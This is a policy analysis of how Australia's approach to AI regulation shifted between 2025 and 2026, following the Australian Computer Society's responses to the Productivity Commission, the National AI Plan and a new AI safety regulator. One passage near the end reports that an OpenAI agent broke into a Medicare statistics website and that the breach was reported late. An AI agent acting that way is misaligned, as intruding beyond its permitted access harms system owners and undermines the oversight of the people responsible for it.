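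The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence separately asked that the definition clearly cover AI that affects "the rights of people at work". That would include software that monitors warehouse staff or sets their shifts. It less clearly covers a job applicant, who is not yet at work, so the hiring tool might still have depended on the general principles or a specific entry in the list.

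Two of the committee's six members, the opposition senators James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented. *Dissenting report* cited the Financial Services Council's warning about red tape in industries that already had their own rules, and the Governance Institute of Australia's suggestion to adapt company, privacy and consumer law. These were essentially the arguments for the Department's first option. They are strongest for banks, which already have detailed duties and a regulator to enforce them, and weakest for a small software company that sells hiring tools.

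Another member, the independent senator David Pocock, wanted faster action. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, he urged the government to introduce guardrails legislation in the next sitting period (Pocock, 2024). The Australian Government (2026) did not reply to the committee until March 2026, after it had dropped the guardrails.

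## The ACS response as the guardrails were dropped, 2025 to 2026

By August 2025 the government still had no law to impose the ten guardrails, and the Productivity Commission, its independent adviser on economic policy, recommended that it stop working on one. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the Commission to find reforms that would raise productivity, which grew more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any other decade for 60 years.

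In the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Productivity Commission (2025) recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until agencies had reviewed existing law for gaps. Even then, it wanted the guardrails to apply only where neither existing laws nor new technology-neutral ones could deal with a harm. A technology-neutral law targets a result, such as discrimination in hiring, whatever tool produces it.

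### The Commission's case for existing law

In the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), dated 10 December, the Commission said it thought AI mostly makes old problems worse. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, but AI lets them do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. The Commission therefore wanted regulators to concentrate on the extra risk. For each use of AI, the responsible agency would ask whether AI made serious harm more likely, who could reduce the risk, and whether existing rules were enough, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. If the government wrote economy-wide rules first, it might duplicate existing laws at high cost and for little benefit.

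For a tool that screens job applications, such a review would check whether discrimination law applies to the software company as well as the employer. If it did not, Parliament could extend the law. Reviewing existing law first is sensible, but the government had already done some of this work. Its two 2024 papers had identified gaps in general terms, while the Commission wanted a review of each use. The medicines regulator had completed its review for medical devices, but the Commission acknowledged that other agencies had not started theirs, so the pause could have been long.

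The Commission also warned that heavy regulation can deter innovation. It cited studies of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. These found that venture investment in technology fell by 24% relative to the United States and that the number of new apps halved. The Commission noted that most of this evidence was short-term. The privacy law is also an imperfect comparison for the guardrails, because it applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the guardrails would have covered only high-risk AI and general-purpose models.

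### The $116 billion estimate

The Productivity Commission said when it released the interim report on 5 August that AI would likely add more than $116 billion to Australian economic activity over the next decade. Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could make Australia "fall behind the curve".

The estimate starts from published studies, which put the effect of AI on multifactor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) at between 0.5% and 13% over ten years. After examining the studies' assumptions, the Productivity Commission judged a gain above 2.3% likely. It converted the 2.3% into a rise of about 4.3% in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, and applied that to the economy at current levels of population, working hours and employment, which gave $116 billion in 2023–24 prices. The Commission called this a "back of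 the envelope estimate" and said there was considerable uncertainty about the size of the gain. With the lowest figure, 0.5%, it got $26 billion.

The $116 billion is probably extra output per year by the end of the decade, since it is 4.3% of about $2.7 trillion, roughly Australia's annual output. The Commission held employment constant in its estimate, so it assumed that workers who lose their jobs to AI find others.

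A bigger problem for the argument is that the estimate covers the whole effect of AI, so it does not measure what the guardrails would have cost. If they had reduced the gain by 5%, the cost would have been about $5.8 billion, which would need to be weighed against the harm they prevented. They could also have increased the gain if they had made businesses more willing to trust AI.

### What changed in the final report

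The Productivity Commission received more than 700 submissions on the interim report but kept the estimate and most of its advice. It removed the separate recommendation for a pause, presumably because the government had dropped the guardrails eight days earlier. Instead, it cited the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of economy-wide regulation to use only as a last resort.

It did relax the test for that last resort. The August version let the government consider AI-specific rules only if technology-neutral ones were not feasible. The December version also let it consider them if technology-neutral rules would not reduce the risk enough. This is an improvement because it is nearly always feasible to write a technology-neutral rule, even if the rule would not work.

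### The ACS reply

The ACS (2025) replied on 8 August, three days after the interim report came out. It supported much of the report, especially the attention to digital skills and innovation, but opposed the pause. Its chief executive, Josh Griggs, agreed with the Commission that regulation should be technology-neutral and that existing frameworks had gaps, but said that delay "risks undermining public confidence and leaving industry in limbo". He wanted clear, risk-based rules that would change with the technology, give businesses certainty and protect the community. He said a pause would also delay the "sovereign capabilities" Australia needed, meaning its ability to build and run its own technology.

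The ACS wanted the government to close gaps in legislation and build skills at the same time. On skills and research it asked for:

- a national framework for technology skills, based on the work of the federal agency Jobs and Skills Australia and aligned with international standards such as SFIA;
- more investment in AI research and adoption;
- easier routes into digital careers, including entry-level cyber security programs, paid training, and job advertisements without unnecessary degree requirements.

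To show the need, the ACS cited its own *Digital Pulse* research, which found that 150,000 businesses had significant or severe shortages of digital skills and that 45% of senior executives reported only basic digital capabilities in their organisations. It also put a "$25B productivity boost" from skills and smart regulation in the release's subheading, but did not explain there how it reached the figure.

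### Would a pause leave industry in limbo?

Some companies were already uncertain about AI regulation. MYOB, which makes accounting software, told the Productivity Commission it wanted to know the status and timing of the guardrails, what counted as high-risk, and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. A pause with no end date would not have settled any of these questions. The healthcare company Montu said unclear rules had made organisations hesitant to adopt AI.

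The ACS was right that a pause would prolong uncertainty, but the government could end that uncertainty by either passing the guardrails or abandoning them. Some of industry had come to prefer something closer to abandoning them. In September 2024 the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA 2024) urged the government to adopt the guardrails swiftly, ideally before the next election. In its later evidence to the Commission, the AIIA complained that unfinished legislation was discouraging investment, and it supported using existing frameworks, with any new laws limited to high-risk uses.

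The Commission and the ACS agreed that public confidence matters. The Commission accepted that consistent, reliable regulation can promote trust in AI and make businesses more willing to invest. But the two bodies disagreed about whether existing law could provide that trust.

The ACS offered no evidence on this point. Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) also claimed that a pause was at odds with what most Australians wanted, but the group campaigns for stronger digital rights. The Commission's report gave better evidence of low confidence, citing a Stanford University index that placed Australia among the least optimistic countries about AI. Yet in a survey of 21 countries, 49% of Australians said they had used AI in the past year, slightly above the 48% average, so people evidently use AI without much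 enthusiasm for it. Low confidence could still put off small businesses, where adoption was lowest, but so could cost or a lack of skills. The ACS's argument is plausible, but nobody had shown that these guardrails would raise confidence enough to affect adoption.

### No "wholesale rethink"

The reply comes closest to a position on an Australian AI Act where the ACS says that, rather than "promote a wholesale rethink of AI regulation", it is calling for "parallel progress" on legislation and skills.

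The sentence most naturally means that the ACS wanted to fix the existing system rather than start again. That fits best with amending current laws sector by sector, but it is also compatible with a framework law, or even a short AI Act that covers only high-risk uses and leaves other laws in place. By opposing a pause on the guardrails, the ACS was asking the government to continue with a proposal that still included an Act as one of its three legal options. Neither this sentence nor the ACS's opposition to the pause establishes whether it supported an AI Act.

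The wording also makes the ACS's disagreement with the Commission look smaller. Both wanted risk-based, technology-neutral regulation and wanted to close gaps in existing law. They differed mainly on whether work on the guardrails should continue in the meantime. The ACS did not explain how guardrails written specifically for AI could be technology-neutral.

### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Instead of establishing the guardrails, it promised to "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", according to *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The law firm MinterEllison's briefing, *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, concluded that there would be no standalone AI Act either, and that organisations would still have to work through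 a patchwork of laws. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that some experts thought existing law inadequate for high-stakes automated decisions, while others liked the plan's focus on innovation.

The plan also gave a role to a new AI Safety Institute, which ministers had announced a week earlier. According to MLex's summary of their statement, *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025), the institute was to monitor and test emerging AI and share what it learned about risks and harms.

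The ACS welcomed the plan. In the ACS's *Australia's New National AI Plan*, Griggs approved of the plan's aims, including keeping Australians safe, but said "there needs to be a greater focus on skills investment". The ACS listed nine highlights, including the Safety Institute, guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and more than $460 million for research, innovation and workforce programs. That money was in existing programs, which may help explain why Griggs wanted a greater focus on skills investment.

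The article did not mention the guardrails, although the ACS had objected to pausing them four months earlier and the government had now dropped them altogether. The ACS may have thought the decision was final, or that it would have more influence on skills, where the government was still spending money. It may have criticised the decision elsewhere. But on this evidence, its opposition did not last long, and skills seem to have mattered more to it than the guardrails.

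### The reply to the Senate committee

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI. The government answered the recommendations in groups and did not expressly accept or reject the proposed law. In effect, it rejected the proposal by repeating that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI.

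The AI Safety Institute was allocated $29.8 million over four years, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute would test the most capable models and advise ministers and regulators, but it "will not be a regulator". If it found a serious fault in a model, it would have to persuade the developer or another agency to act. The independent regulator in the Department's proposal for an AI Act could have enforced the guardrails itself.

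Meanwhile, existing laws were changing. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they make largely by computer, if those decisions affect people's rights or interests. A job applicant might learn from such a policy that an employer uses screening software. The guardrails would have required the employer to tell applicants about the software and give them a way to challenge the result.

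The government also addressed some of what the ACS wanted on skills. It offered one million free places on a short online AI course, which may help office workers use chatbots sensibly but will not qualify anyone to audit a hiring tool. The government said the National AI Centre was also working with professional associations to make training available to their members.

### The Office of AI and the legislated standards

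On 15 July 2026 the government returned to legislation. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, with a bill planned for early 2027 (Albanese, 2026). He also set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the work.

The standards differed greatly from the guardrails. Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use as little water as practical. Artists, writers and journalists would control whether companies could train AI on their work. None of these rules would require employers to test their hiring software for bias. Albanese said that he did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk".

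*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, an article on the ACS's news site Information Age, reported that in 2025 the government had "dumped plans" for a dedicated AI Act. That overstates how far the plans had got, since an Act was only one of the options. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the site that aspiration and voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

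For most other risks, ministers kept to existing law. That July, Rowland, Wells and colleagues promised a digital duty of care for AI companies, further privacy reform and a review of consumer law in a joint release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They also planned better rules for automated decisions, but only those made by federal agencies. They argued that strong safeguards build the trust people need to adopt AI. Griggs had said something similar a year earlier.

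The ACS, now led by Prins Ralston, welcomed both the Office of AI and the legislated standards. It wanted funding for skills as well as regulation, and Ralston said in the ACS release that data centres would be only as sovereign as the professionals who ran them. Eight days later, in *Shaping AI = Skilling Our People* (ACS, 2026), he asked the government to treat AI and cyber security skills as core national infrastructure and to fund accredited micro-credentials (short, focused qualifications). In August, when South Australia announced a royal commission into AI, the ACS (2026) repeated the point and said the state would need another 10,000 technology workers by 2035.

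The argument about skills is sound but incomplete. A regulator needs people who can test models, and an employer needs staff who can tell when its software is going wrong. But skilled staff can do little if their employer ignores what they find and no law requires it to act. The ACS was far more specific about what training to fund than about what the law should require, though it did not present skills as a substitute for regulation.

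The ACS had some success. In August, National Cabinet (2026), the meeting of the prime minister with state and territory leaders, agreed to work on mandatory data centre standards and to support skills and training opportunities, but announced no money for them.

### A regulator after all

The government's position changed again on 10 November 2026, when Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. An OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics website in June, and according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, OpenAI took three months to report it, in an email to a generic public inbox. AI companies would have to:

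- maintain security controls while they develop and deploy AI;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- report cyber security incidents to the government;
- allow independent assessments of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the technology and the rules change.

The regulator could impose heavy penalties. The government planned to include these duties in the same legislation as the data centre and copyright rules, so they were not yet law.

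Several of the obligations resemble the guardrails, particularly those on risk management and independent assessment. But White described them in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* as duties for frontier developers, which is close to what the Gradient Institute asked for in 2023. They probably wouldn't apply to a small company that sells hiring software, or to the supermarket that buys it.

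The announcement also strengthens the ACS's earlier complaint about uncertainty. The government had dropped the guardrails to rely on existing law, and within a year it was planning new AI legislation and a new regulator. Albanese said that AI had lost public acceptance in places without guardrails or standards. A news search found no ACS reaction to the November plan, although independent assessments of frontier models would need the kind of expertise the ACS wants the government to fund.
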